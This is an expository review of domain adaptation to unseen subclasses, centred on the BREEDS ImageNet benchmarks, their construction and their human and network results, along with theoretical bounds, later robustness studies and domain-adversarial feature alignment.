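# Domain adaptation to unseen subclasses and the evidence from the BREEDS benchmarks

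## Unlabelled target data and the problem of unseen subclasses

An image classifier learns the label "dog" from photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese, and then has to label photographs of Great Pyrenees and papillons. The right answer is still "dog", but the classifier has never had a labelled picture of either new breed. This is a case of distribution shift, a mismatch between the data a model trains on and the data it has to work on. The four breeds come from Living-17, one of four benchmark tasks that *BREEDS* (Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry, 2020) created by regrouping the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Living-17 has seventeen labels, all of them kinds of animal, and the subclasses under each label change after training. "Bear", for instance, covers sloth bears and American black bears in training, and polar bears and brown bears afterwards.

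The classifier predicts a superclass, such as "dog", whose subclasses are the original ImageNet classes inside it, such as "papillon". It is trained on labelled data from the source domain and must work on data from the target domain. Under subclass shift, the two domains have the same superclasses but no subclasses in common.

Standard training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation or ERM, makes the average error on the labelled source images as small as possible and ignores the target. In unsupervised domain adaptation the learner also receives target images, without their labels. It can look at thousands of papillons, but nobody tells it that they are dogs. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, give the usual statement of the goal, which is a classifier h with a low target error:

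εₜ(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y, for a random target image x with true label y.

The learner cannot compute the target error εₜ(h) because it has no target labels. It can estimate the source error εₛ(h), the probability that h misclassifies a source image, and it can compare the source images with the target images. Any method has to achieve a low εₜ(h) using only that estimate and that comparison.

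### Neighbouring problems

Santurkar and colleagues call their setting "subpopulation shift", a term that also has a milder meaning. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks for shifts that occur in practice, uses it to mean that every group in the test data already appears in training and only the proportions change. Cai, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift*, cite an example in which the class "vehicle" is half cars and half motorcycles in the source, and one tenth cars and nine tenths motorcycles in the target. A learner there can give its labelled motorcycles more weight, but in BREEDS it has no labelled examples of the target subclasses, such as papillons.

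*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes "attribute imbalance", where some attribute, such as a breed, is rare in training, from "attribute generalization", where the attribute has zero probability in training but a positive probability at test. It classifies Living-17 as attribute generalization. In its tests of twenty algorithms on twelve datasets, existing methods beat standard training when the shift involved misleading correlations or unequal class sizes, but not under the other types of shift. None of the algorithms learned from target images, so the results don't show how much unlabelled target data could help.

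A style shift changes how images depict objects but not which kinds of object they depict. Shen and colleagues give the example of photographs and sketches, and Cai and colleagues mention colour and greyscale photographs. In a style shift, a single change, such as the loss of colour, applies across all classes. Subclass shift has no such common change, since the differences between a bloodhound and a papillon have little to do with those between a black bear and a polar bear.

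Zero-shot learning differs from subclass shift in that the test classes have new labels. A model trained on "bloodhound" would have to answer "papillon", which it can only do with some outside description of the new class. Xian, Lampert and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Learning*, describe the usual choice, a list of visual attributes for each class, which connects the classes the model has seen to those it has not. They call methods that also get unlabelled images of the new classes "transductive". Under subclass shift, the model needs no outside description because the set of possible labels stays the same.

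In open-set domain adaptation, some target images belong to none of the listed classes. Panareda Busto and Gall (2017) introduced the problem in *Open Set Domain Adaptation*, with a test on pictures of office objects. Ten classes were common to both domains, and the classifier had to mark everything else in the target "unknown". In *Open Set Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Saito, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018) gave the classifier K + 1 outputs, one for each of K known classes and one for "unknown", so that the network could either move each target image towards the source images or reject it. Rejecting a papillon would be a sensible response to an unfamiliar animal, but under subclass shift it would be a mistake, because the papillon's label is on the list. As Saito and colleagues point out, it is impossible to tell without target labels whether the target images belong to the source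 classes. The design of BREEDS guarantees that every target image has its label on the list, which is information that the unlabelled images alone do not provide.

### Covariate shift without overlap

The classical assumption about changing data is covariate shift. Under this assumption, p(y|x), the probability of label y given image x, stays the same in both domains, while p(x), the frequency of each image, changes. This seems to fit the dogs, because a papillon is a dog in both domains even though the source contains no papillons.

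Where the source covers the target, the assumption is enough to solve the problem. The learner weights each labelled source image by

w(x) = pₜ(x) / pₛ(x),

the ratio of its frequency in the target to its frequency in the source, and the weighted average error on source images is then an estimate of the target error. In the vehicle example, if cars and motorcycles otherwise look the same in both domains, each car gets the weight 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and each motorcycle 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state the condition for this to work: pₛ(x) has to stay above some fixed positive number at every x that occurs in the target. When that number is very small, a few images carry huge weights and the estimate becomes erratic.

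Subclass shift violates the condition completely. No bloodhound occurs in the target, so pₜ(x) is zero for every labelled dog in the source, and the same is true of bears and every other class. Every weight is therefore zero, which makes the weighted error zero for every classifier. The images that should receive weight are the unlabelled ones.

Shen and colleagues note that covariate shift holds trivially when the two domains share no inputs, since there is then no image on which their labelling rules could differ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives a small example in which source and target points alternate along a line, like the odd and even marks on a ruler. All the source points have label 0 and all the target points have label 1. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both sets. The classifiers in the example cut the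 line in two, and the one that does best on the source gets nearly every target point wrong.

Their theorems extend this to every possible learner, and the same argument applies to animals. Consider a version of Living-17 with only the labels "dog" and "domestic cat", and two ways of labelling the target images. In the first, the Great Pyrenees and papillons are dogs, and the Persian and Siamese cats are cats. In the second, the target labels are swapped, while the source labels stay the same. Both satisfy covariate shift. The learner receives the same labelled source images and the same unlabelled target images in both cases, so it has to return the same classifier. Every target image that this classifier gets right under one labelling it gets wrong under the other. Its two target error rates therefore add up to 1, and at least one of them is ½ or more, which is no better than tossing a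 coin. This is true for samples of any size, so more images do not help.

We can dismiss the possibility that papillons aren't dogs because they look like other dogs, but this reasoning assumes that similar images tend to share a label. Covariate shift does not include this assumption. It only requires that the same image have the same label probabilities in the source and target domains. Any method that works under subclass shift must therefore get its assumption about similarity from elsewhere, and methods differ largely in where they get it.

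### The Ben-David bound

Much of the later work starts from a theorem in Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It needs neither overlap between the domains nor an identical label rule. Let H be a set of classifiers, for instance all those that a given neural network can represent, and for simplicity let there be just two labels. Then for every h in H:

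εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term on the right is the source error, which in the example is the error on new photographs of bloodhounds, Pekinese and the other source subclasses. Standard training already makes this error small.

The second term measures how different the domains are, as far as classifiers in H can detect. Any two classifiers from H disagree with each other at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two rates over all pairs of classifiers. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the learner can estimate d from its unlabelled images. In practice, it trains a classifier to distinguish source images from target images, and the better that classifier performs, the larger the divergence. A network flexible enough to recognise dog breeds could represent two classifiers that agree on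 all bloodhounds and Pekinese and disagree on all Great Pyrenees and papillons. If the same is true across the other labels, d reaches its maximum of 2, half of it is 1, and the inequality holds for any classifier, however inaccurate.

The last term, λ, is the smallest value of εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) that any single classifier in H achieves. A learner could find this best joint classifier if it had labels for all four breeds. If H contained only rules about coat colour, λ would probably be large, and a rule that fitted the source would do poorly on the target. For a modern network and four breeds of dog, λ is probably small, but the learner cannot check this because computing λ requires target labels.

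The proof is short. Call the best joint classifier h*.

1. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target images.
2. By the definition of d, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on source images by at most ½ d.
3. On source images, h and h* disagree at most as often as one or the other is wrong, so at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*).

Adding these up gives εₛ(h) + ½ d + λ, where λ is the sum of the two errors of h*. With finite samples, the theorem has another term that shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows.

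The bound needs both d and λ. In the impossibility paper, Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift does not guarantee success when only one of the two is small. In the example of alternating points on the line, d is small because the classifiers in H can barely distinguish the domains, but λ is close to 1.

The bound suggests making d smaller. If raw images of bloodhounds and papillons are too easy to distinguish, we can compute d on features, the internal description that a network derives from each image, and train the network until the features of the two domains look alike. But λ then depends on the features too, and Johansson and colleagues use a toy problem to show that this strategy can fail badly. In an animal version of their problem, each image has two properties, coat colour and face shape, and face shape alone determines whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Dogs are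 dark and cats are pale in the source, and the colours are swapped in the target. Dogs and cats are equally common in both domains.

A network that keeps only face shape has zero source error and zero divergence, since both domains contain the same mixture of faces. A network that keeps only coat colour also has zero source error and zero divergence, but it misclassifies every target animal, while the face-shape network classifies them all correctly. This difference shows up only in λ, which is 0 for face shape and 1 for colour, and which can't be determined from the available data. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, from the same year, gives another counterexample, in which the distribution of inputs within each class changes between the domains, much as it does for "dog" when the breeds change.

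A large divergence does not mean that the target error is large either, because the inequality gives only an upper limit. A classifier may classify papillons accurately even if its features clearly separate them from bloodhounds.

### Three ways to use the unlabelled images

Feature alignment follows the bound most directly. The network learns the source labels while adjusting its features until source and target images are hard to distinguish. This is meant to ensure that the features that identify a bloodhound as a dog also identify a papillon as one.

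Pseudo-labelling takes a classifier trained on the source, uses it to label the target images, and continues training on those guesses as though they were true labels. For the right labels to spread to other images, enough of the early guesses must be right, or the new images must lie close enough to correctly labelled ones.

Contrastive pretraining first trains a network without labels on images from both domains. The network learns to produce similar features for altered views of the same image, such as two different crops, and dissimilar features for views of different images. It then learns the superclasses from the labelled source images alone.

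## How BREEDS is built, and how people and standard models score on it

To judge how much unlabelled photographs of papillons help a classifier, we need to know how well it does without them. We also need evidence that the target labels make visual sense, since no method can learn labels that don't. Santurkar and colleagues provided both when they introduced the benchmarks, by scoring ordinary networks and testing human annotators. Both results depend on how they grouped ImageNet's classes.

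### From WordNet to a visual hierarchy

Each of ImageNet's thousand classes is an entry in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. "Papillon" is below "dog", which is below "mammal" and eventually "entity". One natural way to define superclasses would be to cut this hierarchy at some depth and treat each branch as a superclass.

WordNet groups objects by the meanings of their names rather than by appearance, which is a problem for image classification. For example, it puts both umbrellas and roofs under "coverings", though they look nothing alike. An entry's depth in the hierarchy is also a poor guide to how specific it is, because the branch under "dog" is 25 times the size of the branch under "cat". Entries can have several parents, so one class may fall under two labels, and a photograph of it then has no single correct label.

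In 2016, Huh, Agrawal and Efros grouped the ImageNet classes automatically, and Santurkar and colleagues use one of their clusterings, with 36 superclasses, to show the problems with this approach. "Organism" contains the entire animal kingdom, while "produce" is far narrower. "Covering" includes both window shades and pyjamas, and it shares 49 ImageNet classes with "commodity", among them the knee pad, the bow tie and the diaper. In a benchmark with such groups, the size of the shift would also vary widely between labels, since swapping some types of bread for others is a much smaller change than swapping some mammals for others.

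So they edited the hierarchy by hand, on two principles. Entries belong together if they look alike, whatever their function, and entries of similar specificity belong at the same distance from the root. Under the second principle "dog" moved to the same level as "cat" and "flower". The edits consisted of four operations:

- Collapsing a node removes an entry and attaches its children to its parents. This gets rid of a needless layer and keeps the rest of the structure.
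- Inserting a node above an entry gives it a dummy parent, which pushes it one level down so that it lines up with entries of similar specificity.
- Deleting a node removes an entry and all its links. Abstract entries such as "covering" went this way.
- Adding an edge connects an entry to a new parent, for example when a deletion has left it without one.

BREEDS also leaves out the ImageNet classes that did not fit anywhere in its hierarchy. Every entry has exactly one parent, so no photograph can carry two labels. The two principles leave plenty of room for judgement, and a different team would surely have built a somewhat different tree.

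### The four tasks

The rest of the procedure is automatic. Santurkar and colleagues write it as a short algorithm whose three main settings are a root, a depth L, and the number N of subclasses per superclass.

1. Find every entry at depth L below the root that has at least N ImageNet classes under it. These entries are the superclasses.
2. For each superclass, draw N of its classes at random.
3. Put half of them in the source domain and half in the target domain.
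4. Label every photograph with its superclass.

BREEDS keeps ImageNet's division into training and test images, so the source and target domains each have both. Source and target accuracy are the shares of test images classified correctly in each domain. The target's training images are for methods that can learn from them without labels.

Both domains come from one dataset, so they should not differ much in how people gathered the photographs. Many other benchmarks compare separately collected datasets, where it is hard to tell the intended shift from unintended differences in how the photographs were gathered.

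| Task | Root | Depth | Superclasses | Subclasses per superclass (source + target) | ImageNet classes in total | Examples of superclasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | entity | 3 | 13 | 20 (10 + 10) | 260 | mammal, furniture |
| Entity-30 | entity | 4 | 30 | 8 (4 + 4) | 240 | fruit, carnivore |
| Living-17 | living thing | 5 | 17 | 4 (2 + 2) | 68 | ape, bear |
| Non-living-26 | non-living thing | 5 | 26 | 4 (2 + 2) | 104 | fence, ball |

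At depth 5, "dog" is its own superclass, and its four breeds, which include the bloodhound and the papillon, were drawn at random. The other labels in Living-17 include "wolf" and "fox". The classifier therefore has to distinguish two target subclasses, the Great Pyrenees (a large white dog) and the white wolf, when the only "wolves" in its training data are coyotes and red wolves.

At depth 4, in Entity-30, dogs fall under "carnivore". The source subclasses are the Italian greyhound, the Bedlington terrier, the basenji and the black-footed ferret. The target subclasses are the flat-coated retriever, the otterhound, the Shih-Tzu and the Boston bull. Dogs make up so much of ImageNet's carnivore branch that all four subclasses drawn for the target are dogs. At depth 3, in Entity-13, dogs fall under "mammal", where they account for three of the ten source subclasses and six of the ten target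 subclasses.

Broader superclasses produce a larger shift, since a llama differs more from a tiger than a papillon does from a bloodhound. But the tasks also differ in the number of labels and the number of training images per label, so Santurkar and colleagues warn against comparing accuracies across tasks.

Some of the groupings are odd despite the editing. In Entity-30, the source subclasses of "footwear" are clogs, loafers, running shoes and maillots, and the target subclasses are sandals, cowboy boots, Christmas stockings and knee pads. A maillot is a swimsuit or a pair of dancer's tights, and knee pads are not worn on the feet. For "fruit", the source has strawberries, pineapples, jackfruit and Granny Smith apples, and the target has buckeyes, acorns, corn and "ear", which in ImageNet means an ear of corn. Botanists count the target subclasses as fruits, but a model trained only on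 the source has little basis for grouping them with pineapples. Non-living-26 puts the parking meter under "timepiece" and the punching bag under "ball".

There are also errors in the other direction, where an "unseen" subclass is hardly new. Non-living-26 has laptops in the source and notebook computers in the target, and Entity-13 has corn in the source and "ear" in the target. A classifier has to extrapolate very little to get these right.

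None of this can distort an average much. Entity-30 has 120 target subclasses of equal weight, so one that is nearly impossible to classify, like the knee pad, lowers the average by at most 0.8 percentage points. A single subclass counts for more in the smaller tasks, about 2 points in Non-living-26 and 3 in Living-17.

### How people do

Santurkar and colleagues tested the groupings on people hired through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each annotator saw two groups of 20 source photographs, for instance bloodhounds and Pekinese in one group and Dungeness and fiddler crabs in the other, and then sorted 12 new photographs into those groups. The groups were unnamed so that people would go by what the photographs showed rather than what they knew about "dogs" or "crabs". The new photographs came from the target domain in the main condition and from the source domain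 in a control condition.

The researchers paired each superclass with three others chosen at random, and three annotators completed each task for 15 cents each. The researchers repeated the process with superclasses from Huh and colleagues' automatic clustering.

People did well on the source photographs and only slightly worse on the target photographs. For Entity-30 and Living-17, the difference was within the confidence interval. People also did better on the BREEDS groups than on the automatic ones, even when the new photographs came from the source. The hand editing therefore seems to have produced groups that are easier to see.

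To compare a network with the annotators, the researchers also had it choose between two superclasses. They used DenseNet-121, the most accurate network they had trained, and counted the superclass it gave the higher probability as its answer. It was clearly more accurate than the annotators on source photographs but less accurate on target photographs.

The human scores show that the target labels are sensible, since people who know the concept can apply it. They don't show that people can extrapolate from bloodhounds to papillons and networks can't. Even with the word "dog" withheld, an adult will recognise twenty photographs of bloodhounds and Pekinese as dogs at once and has seen plenty of other breeds, whereas the network has never seen a dog outside the source domain. The scores therefore leave open whether the source photographs alone are enough to learn the concept.

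Choosing between two classes is also much easier than the task the networks face elsewhere. Guessing gets half the answers right, and the class randomly paired with "dog" is more often something like "crab" or "turtle" than "wolf". Nobody measured people on the full choice among seventeen labels, so there is no human score to compare with the networks' scores on the full tasks. The annotators also scored lower than a network on source photographs, so some of their errors may reflect haste or confusion about what the unnamed groups had in common, and their scores are probably not the best that people can do.

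### Standard training

For the full tasks, Santurkar and colleagues trained six networks on labelled source images only: AlexNet, VGG-11, DenseNet-121, and three sizes of ResNet, a widely used family of image networks. Training ran until the networks stopped improving, which took 300 passes through the data for the two Entity tasks and 450 for the other two. These are the results, in per cent, for ResNet-50, the largest of the ResNets:

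| Task | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Target accuracy after retraining the last layer | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 91.5 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 7.7 |
| Entity-30 | 89.3 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 3.3 |
| Living-17 | 92.4 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 5.9 |
| Non-living-26 | 88.1 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 3.8 |

Accuracy falls by 29 points on Entity-13, 38 on Entity-30, 34 on Living-17 and 46 on Non-living-26. Across all networks, Santurkar and colleagues report drops of more than 30% in most cases. Accuracy on the target subclasses is still at least eight times what guessing would achieve. Standard training on bloodhounds and Pekinese already carries over to other dogs to a considerable degree, and a method that uses unlabelled target images starts from 58% on Living-17, where guessing would achieve 6%.

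The 95% confidence interval for the Living-17 target score is about ±2.4 points, compared with about ±1.2 for the Entity tasks. Living-17 has only 1,700 target test images, 50 for each of 34 subclasses, and sampling those images would alone produce an interval of roughly that width. The interval therefore leaves out variation between training runs and variation from how the subclasses were split between domains. A difference of one or two points on Living-17 is weak evidence of a real difference in performance.

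The drop in accuracy from source to target varies widely across superclasses. Source accuracy is fairly uniform, which suggests that the labels are about equally hard to learn. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that some superclasses may be broader than others, or that networks may be more sensitive to new subclasses for some labels. Their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

Networks with higher source accuracy also tended to have higher target accuracy. They typically kept a larger fraction of their source accuracy on the target than AlexNet, the baseline, so subclass shift did not reduce every network's accuracy by the same proportion. This means that ordinary progress in image classification helps with unseen subclasses too.

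Among the ResNets, however, the link between source and target accuracy is hard to see. On Living-17, ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 have source accuracies of 92.0%, 92.8% and 92.4%, and target accuracies of 58.2%, 59.7% and 58.2%. The differences between the models are all within the margin of error. The link must come mostly from the wider gap between AlexNet and the newer designs.

### Retraining the last layer

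The earlier layers of such a network compute features from the image, and the last layer turns them into a prediction with one linear function per label. The network can therefore misclassify a papillon for two reasons. The features may not distinguish papillons from, say, foxes, or they may distinguish them well but the last layer, which has only learned from other breeds, puts the boundary in the wrong place.

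To separate the two, Santurkar and colleagues froze the features and retrained only the last layer on labelled training images from the target. This linear probe tests what a linear classifier can get out of fixed features. It is a diagnostic test, not a method of unsupervised adaptation, because it needs target labels.

Retraining the last layer raised ResNet-50's target accuracy on Living-17 from 58.2% to 86.0%, recovering about four fifths of the accuracy lost between source and target. It recovered about three quarters of the loss on Non-living-26, just under 70% on Entity-30 and a little under 60% on Entity-13. Much of the loss therefore comes from how the last layer uses the features. But the retrained networks were still less accurate than networks trained entirely on labelled target images, so the features could also be better.

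The probe's accuracy is biased upward because the researchers tried thirteen learning rates for the last layer and chose the one with the highest accuracy on the target test images. Using target labels to choose settings is called oracle selection. With thousands of test images and thirteen options, the bias is probably small.

A more serious reservation is that a probe can succeed without any feature that stands for "dog" in general. Given labelled examples of Great Pyrenees and papillons, the retrained layer can use any combination of features that separates those two breeds from the other target animals, even one that would be useless for bloodhounds. An accuracy of 86% therefore shows that the information about the new subclasses is there, but not that the network had a general concept of a dog and only drew its boundary in the wrong place.

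### Easier and harder splits

The four standard tasks divide subclasses between source and target at random. In an appendix, Santurkar and colleagues also made easier and harder splits, using distance in the hierarchy. In an easier split, the source and target subclasses share a parent. For example, some terriers might be in the source and other terriers in the target. In a harder split, the two sets are further apart, so all the source dogs might be terriers and all the target dogs spaniels.

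Source accuracy was about the same however the researchers split the subclasses between source and target. Target accuracy varied drastically and was lowest for the hardest split. After the researchers retrained the last layer on labelled target images, networks from all the splits reached comparable target accuracy. So the features seem to be about as usable for distant subclasses as for close ones. The boundary that the network learned from the source fits less well as the target subclasses get more distant.

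Unseen subclasses thus vary widely in difficulty, and the random splits are one point in that range. Santurkar and colleagues expect random splits to produce tasks of comparable difficulty. This is more plausible for Entity-13, which has ten source and ten target subclasses per superclass, than for Living-17, where only two dog breeds are in the source and two in the target. The papillon, a target breed, is a toy spaniel, so it would presumably have been easier to classify if the split had put another spaniel in the source.

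### Training changes that use no target data

Researchers have developed many ways to make networks less sensitive to noise and other disturbances, and some of these might also help with new subclasses. The idea is that they discourage a network from relying on certain features, such as fine texture, and so push it towards others, such as shape. If the others are more stable from breed to breed, target accuracy should rise. Santurkar and colleagues tried four:

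- Adversarial training alters each training image by the small change that most increases the network's error, up to a size ε, and trains on the result. They used ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.
- Erase noise blanks out a random block of the image, covering between 2% and 33% of it, half of the time.
- Gaussian noise adds random variation to every pixel.
- Stylised training uses versions of the photographs with altered textures, to make the network rely more on shape.

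All of these can lower source accuracy, so the researchers judged them by relative accuracy, which is target accuracy divided by source accuracy. For ResNet-18 on Living-17, the scores in per cent come out as follows:

| Training | Source | Target | Relative accuracy | Target after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0 | 58.2 | 63.3 | 83.4 |
| Erase noise | 93.1 | 59.6 | 64.0 | 85.1 |
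| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 90.4 | 55.8 | 61.7 | 83.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 88.6 | 53.9 | 60.9 | 80.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 80.1 | 46.2 | 57.6 | 77.3 |
| Stylised images | 79.2 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 72.7 |

Of the four changes, only erase noise helps here, and by less than the margin of error. Adversarial training does a little better on other tasks. Its best result is with ResNet-50 on Entity-13 at ε = 0.5, where relative accuracy rises from 68.3% to 70.1%, the largest improvement from any of the four changes on any task. Santurkar and colleagues describe the effects of erase noise and adversarial training as small yet non-trivial. "Non-trivial" is less well supported than "small", since erase noise lowers relative accuracy in three of its eight comparisons with standard training.

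Relative accuracy is not a perfectly fair measure either. If more accurate networks keep a larger fraction of their accuracy anyway, a change that lowers source accuracy should also lower relative accuracy. Gaussian noise may have scored poorly partly because the networks trained with it learned the source less well, and the researchers say that a different amount of noise might have done better. They did not search thoroughly for the best settings of any of these methods.

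Adversarial training looks better once the last layer is retrained on labelled target images. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 (ε = 0.5) then beats the standard one by 0.8 to 2.3 points on all four tasks, and reaches 87.2% on Living-17. Santurkar and colleagues take this as a sign that adversarial training produces features that transfer better to related domains. But the smaller ResNet-18 does slightly worse after adversarial training on all four tasks, so the benefit, if real, depends on the network. Stylised training gives the lowest retrained accuracy on every task, which suggests that texture helps in recognising new subclasses.

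The published version of the paper adds that these kinds of training help much more with corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, than with subclass shift. It concludes that subclass shift may require different methods.

### The "Change is Hard" results on Living-17

Yang and colleagues compared twenty algorithms on twelve datasets, including Living-17. They started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet for their other photographic datasets but trained from scratch on Living-17, presumably because ImageNet contains labelled images of the subclasses that are meant to be unseen, such as papillons. The Living-17 results omit the three algorithms that require a group label for each training image. Two of these, CORAL and MMD, match feature distributions between groups, so the benchmark doesn't test feature alignment on Living-17.

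With standard training, Yang and colleagues' network classified 27.7% of the target images correctly, while Santurkar and colleagues had reported 58.2% for the same type of network. The gap is probably due to differences in training. Yang and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 50 to 100 passes through the data at their batch sizes, compared with 450 passes for the BREEDS networks. They searched learning rates up to 0.01, a tenth of the rate used in BREEDS, and prepared the images only by resizing them, cropping them centrally and applying a standard adjustment to pixel values. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences. But two versions of "standard training" on the same task differ by about 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the loss from subclass shift itself, so it is risky to compare any method with a baseline from another paper.

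The 27.7% is an average over all target images, but the benchmark's main measure is accuracy on the worst group. In their appendix, Yang and colleagues report that standard training has an accuracy of 5.7% on the worst single class, about the same as random guessing among seventeen labels.

The best algorithm averaged 33.1%. It trains the network normally, then retrains the last layer with extra weight on rare classes. But Living-17 has no rare classes, because every label has the same number of training images. As expected, three other algorithms that reweight classes score 27.7%, the same as standard training. A fourth draws equal numbers of images from every class, which should also make almost no difference, but it scores 31.4%. If a method that should be equivalent to standard training can gain 3.7 points through random search for settings and chance variation between runs, the best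 algorithm's 5.4-point lead over standard training is weak evidence that it helps with unseen breeds.

Another of the algorithms, deep feature reweighting, retrains the last layer on a held-out validation set, which for Living-17 consists of further images of source subclasses. It scores 26.3%, slightly below standard training. In BREEDS, retraining the last layer on labelled target images raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The two results come from different networks, but the contrast makes sense, because more images of source subclasses, such as bloodhounds, provide no information about where target subclasses, such as papillons, lie in the network's feature space.

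Across all the datasets with unseen attributes, balancing the training of either the features or the last layer lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average. Balancing the training of the last layer raised accuracy by 8.1 points under misleading correlations and by 11.9 under unequal class sizes. The 0.4-point average is not very informative for Living-17, which had nothing to balance.

Pretraining on larger image collections did help with unseen groups on NICO++, a dataset of objects in settings such as grass, rock or dim light, where some combinations of object and setting are missing from training. A vision transformer, another common type of image network, classified 33% of the worst group correctly after pretraining on standard ImageNet, and 50% after pretraining on either a larger version of ImageNet or 3.6 billion Instagram pictures. The larger collections may simply have contained the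 missing combinations. Yang and colleagues did not run this comparison on Living-17.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

A direct successor to that benchmark is a method by To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, who tested it on nine of the datasets, including Living-17 with the same splits. They keep the features from standard training and replace the last layer with a set of prototypes, which are points in the space of features. Each class has several. The closer an image's features are to a prototype, the more probable its class becomes:

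P(y|x) ∝ exp(−D(f(x), p_y)),

where f(x) stands for the features of image x, p_y for a prototype of class y, and D for a scaled distance. The classifier averages these probabilities over the whole set. An extra penalty during training keeps the prototypes of one class from resembling each other, so that they settle on different features.

This might help with new breeds because a single boundary for "dog" may rest on whatever bloodhounds and Pekinese have in common, whereas with several prototypes a papillon only has to resemble dogs in one of several respects. To and colleagues report that their method often beats earlier ones in worst-group accuracy, and that the cases where it does well include unseen attributes. They train the prototypes on part of the validation set, so on Living-17 the method still learns from source subclasses only.

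*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) replaces the ordinary classifier with a generative one. An ordinary classifier learns what distinguishes the classes, and a single cue may be enough for that. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like as a whole, then picks the class under which a new image is most probable. The paper used diffusion models, the technique behind many image generators, and trained them from scratch on the source images of Living-17 and Entity-30. At a given source accuracy, their target accuracy was higher than that of the networks in the original BREEDS paper, including those trained with adversarial training or stronger augmentation (random alterations of the training images). The gain was much larger on Entity-30 than on Living-17. This result is more promising than those of the four training changes in BREEDS, and the method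 also needs no target images.

Researchers have since used the tasks in other ways. *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition* (2025) uses Living-17 and Entity-30 to test classifiers that learn from only 4, 8 or 16 images. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses all four tasks, with separate test sets for familiar and new subclasses, and adds newly collected and corrupted images to both sets.

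*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) contains the closest thing to a larger BREEDS. Its main test groups ImageNet classes into 25 broad categories, with 383 subclasses in training and about ten times as many (3,872) held out. Hendrycks and Dietterich ran a similar test in 2019, also using ImageNet classes outside the usual 1,000. A second test groups biological species into 25 orders, with 3,427 species in training and another 3,427 held out. Its hierarchy comes from biology, so it avoids judgment calls such as whether a knee pad counts as footwear. The study also includes Living-17 and Non-living-26.

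Its main concern is calibration, meaning how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. The Living-17 results of Yang and colleagues show a large mismatch. Their standard network was right 27.7% of the time and had a calibration error of 59.6 points, which would correspond to an average confidence of up to 87%. Calibration matters for pseudo-labelling because many such methods use the network's confidence to decide which of its guesses to trust.

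## Feature alignment and the RLSbench comparison of thirteen methods

Santurkar and colleagues recovered most of the accuracy lost on Living-17 by retraining the last layer on labelled target images. A learner without target labels can't redraw the boundary between the labels this way. Feature alignment instead tries to change the features so that papillons fall where bloodhounds do and the old boundary fits both. It has to match the two domains without knowing which target images are dogs.

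### The domain-adversarial objective

The standard alignment method is the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, from Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. It has three parts. An encoder φ turns an image x into features φ(x), a label predictor h turns the features into a probability for each label, and a domain classifier D guesses from the same features whether the image came from the source or the target. Training revolves around one quantity:

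J(φ, h, D) = (average label loss on source images) − c × (average domain loss on all images)

The label loss for an image is log(1/p), where p is the probability that h gives to the correct label. When h is confident, the loss is close to zero if h is right and large if it is wrong. Only source images contribute to the label loss, because only they have labels. The domain loss has the same form, with the domain in place of the label, and all images contribute to it because the domain of every image is known. The constant c sets the weight of alignment relative to accuracy on the source.

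Training adjusts the encoder and the label predictor to minimize J, and the domain classifier D to maximize it. D affects only the domain loss, which J subtracts, so D raises J by getting better at telling the domains apart. The encoder lowers J by making them harder to tell apart. If the two domains supply equally many images, D can always give each image a 50% probability of being source, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, per image. The best possible D therefore never has a higher loss than this, whatever the encoder. If its loss equals log 2, the encoder has removed all the domain information that D could use.

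This follows the Ben-David bound closely. If the best domain classifier misclassifies a fraction e of the images, then 2(1 − 2e) estimates the divergence between the domains. The estimate is 2 when D makes no mistakes and 0 when D does no better than chance. DANN therefore reduces the source error and the divergence together, but nothing in J keeps λ, the last term of the bound, small.

Ganin and colleagues train the encoder and the domain classifier D against each other using ordinary training with one extra component, a gradient reversal layer between the two. The layer passes the features on unchanged but flips the sign of the gradient that comes back from D. The same training step therefore makes D better at recognising the domain and the encoder better at producing features that make the domain harder to recognise. D is not needed after training.

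The same paper includes a toy problem well suited to DANN. The source is two interlocking half-moons, one for each class, with 150 labelled points in each. The target is the same figure rotated by 35 degrees, with 300 unlabelled points. An ordinary network misclassified some of the rotated points, while DANN classified every point in both domains correctly. The same rotation applies to every point and is small enough to leave most of them near their own class, whereas under subclass shift no single change turns the source into the target.

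Two variants change what gets compared. Conditional DANN (CDANN) gives the domain classifier the label predictor's probabilities along with the features, so that it can compare source dogs with target images the network classifies as dogs. Maximum Classifier Discrepancy (MCD) replaces the domain classifier with two label predictors, which learn to disagree on target images while the encoder learns to make them agree. CDANN looks better suited to matching dogs with dogs, but it relies on the network's predictions, so if the network classifies a papillon as a cat, CDANN will compare it with the source cats.

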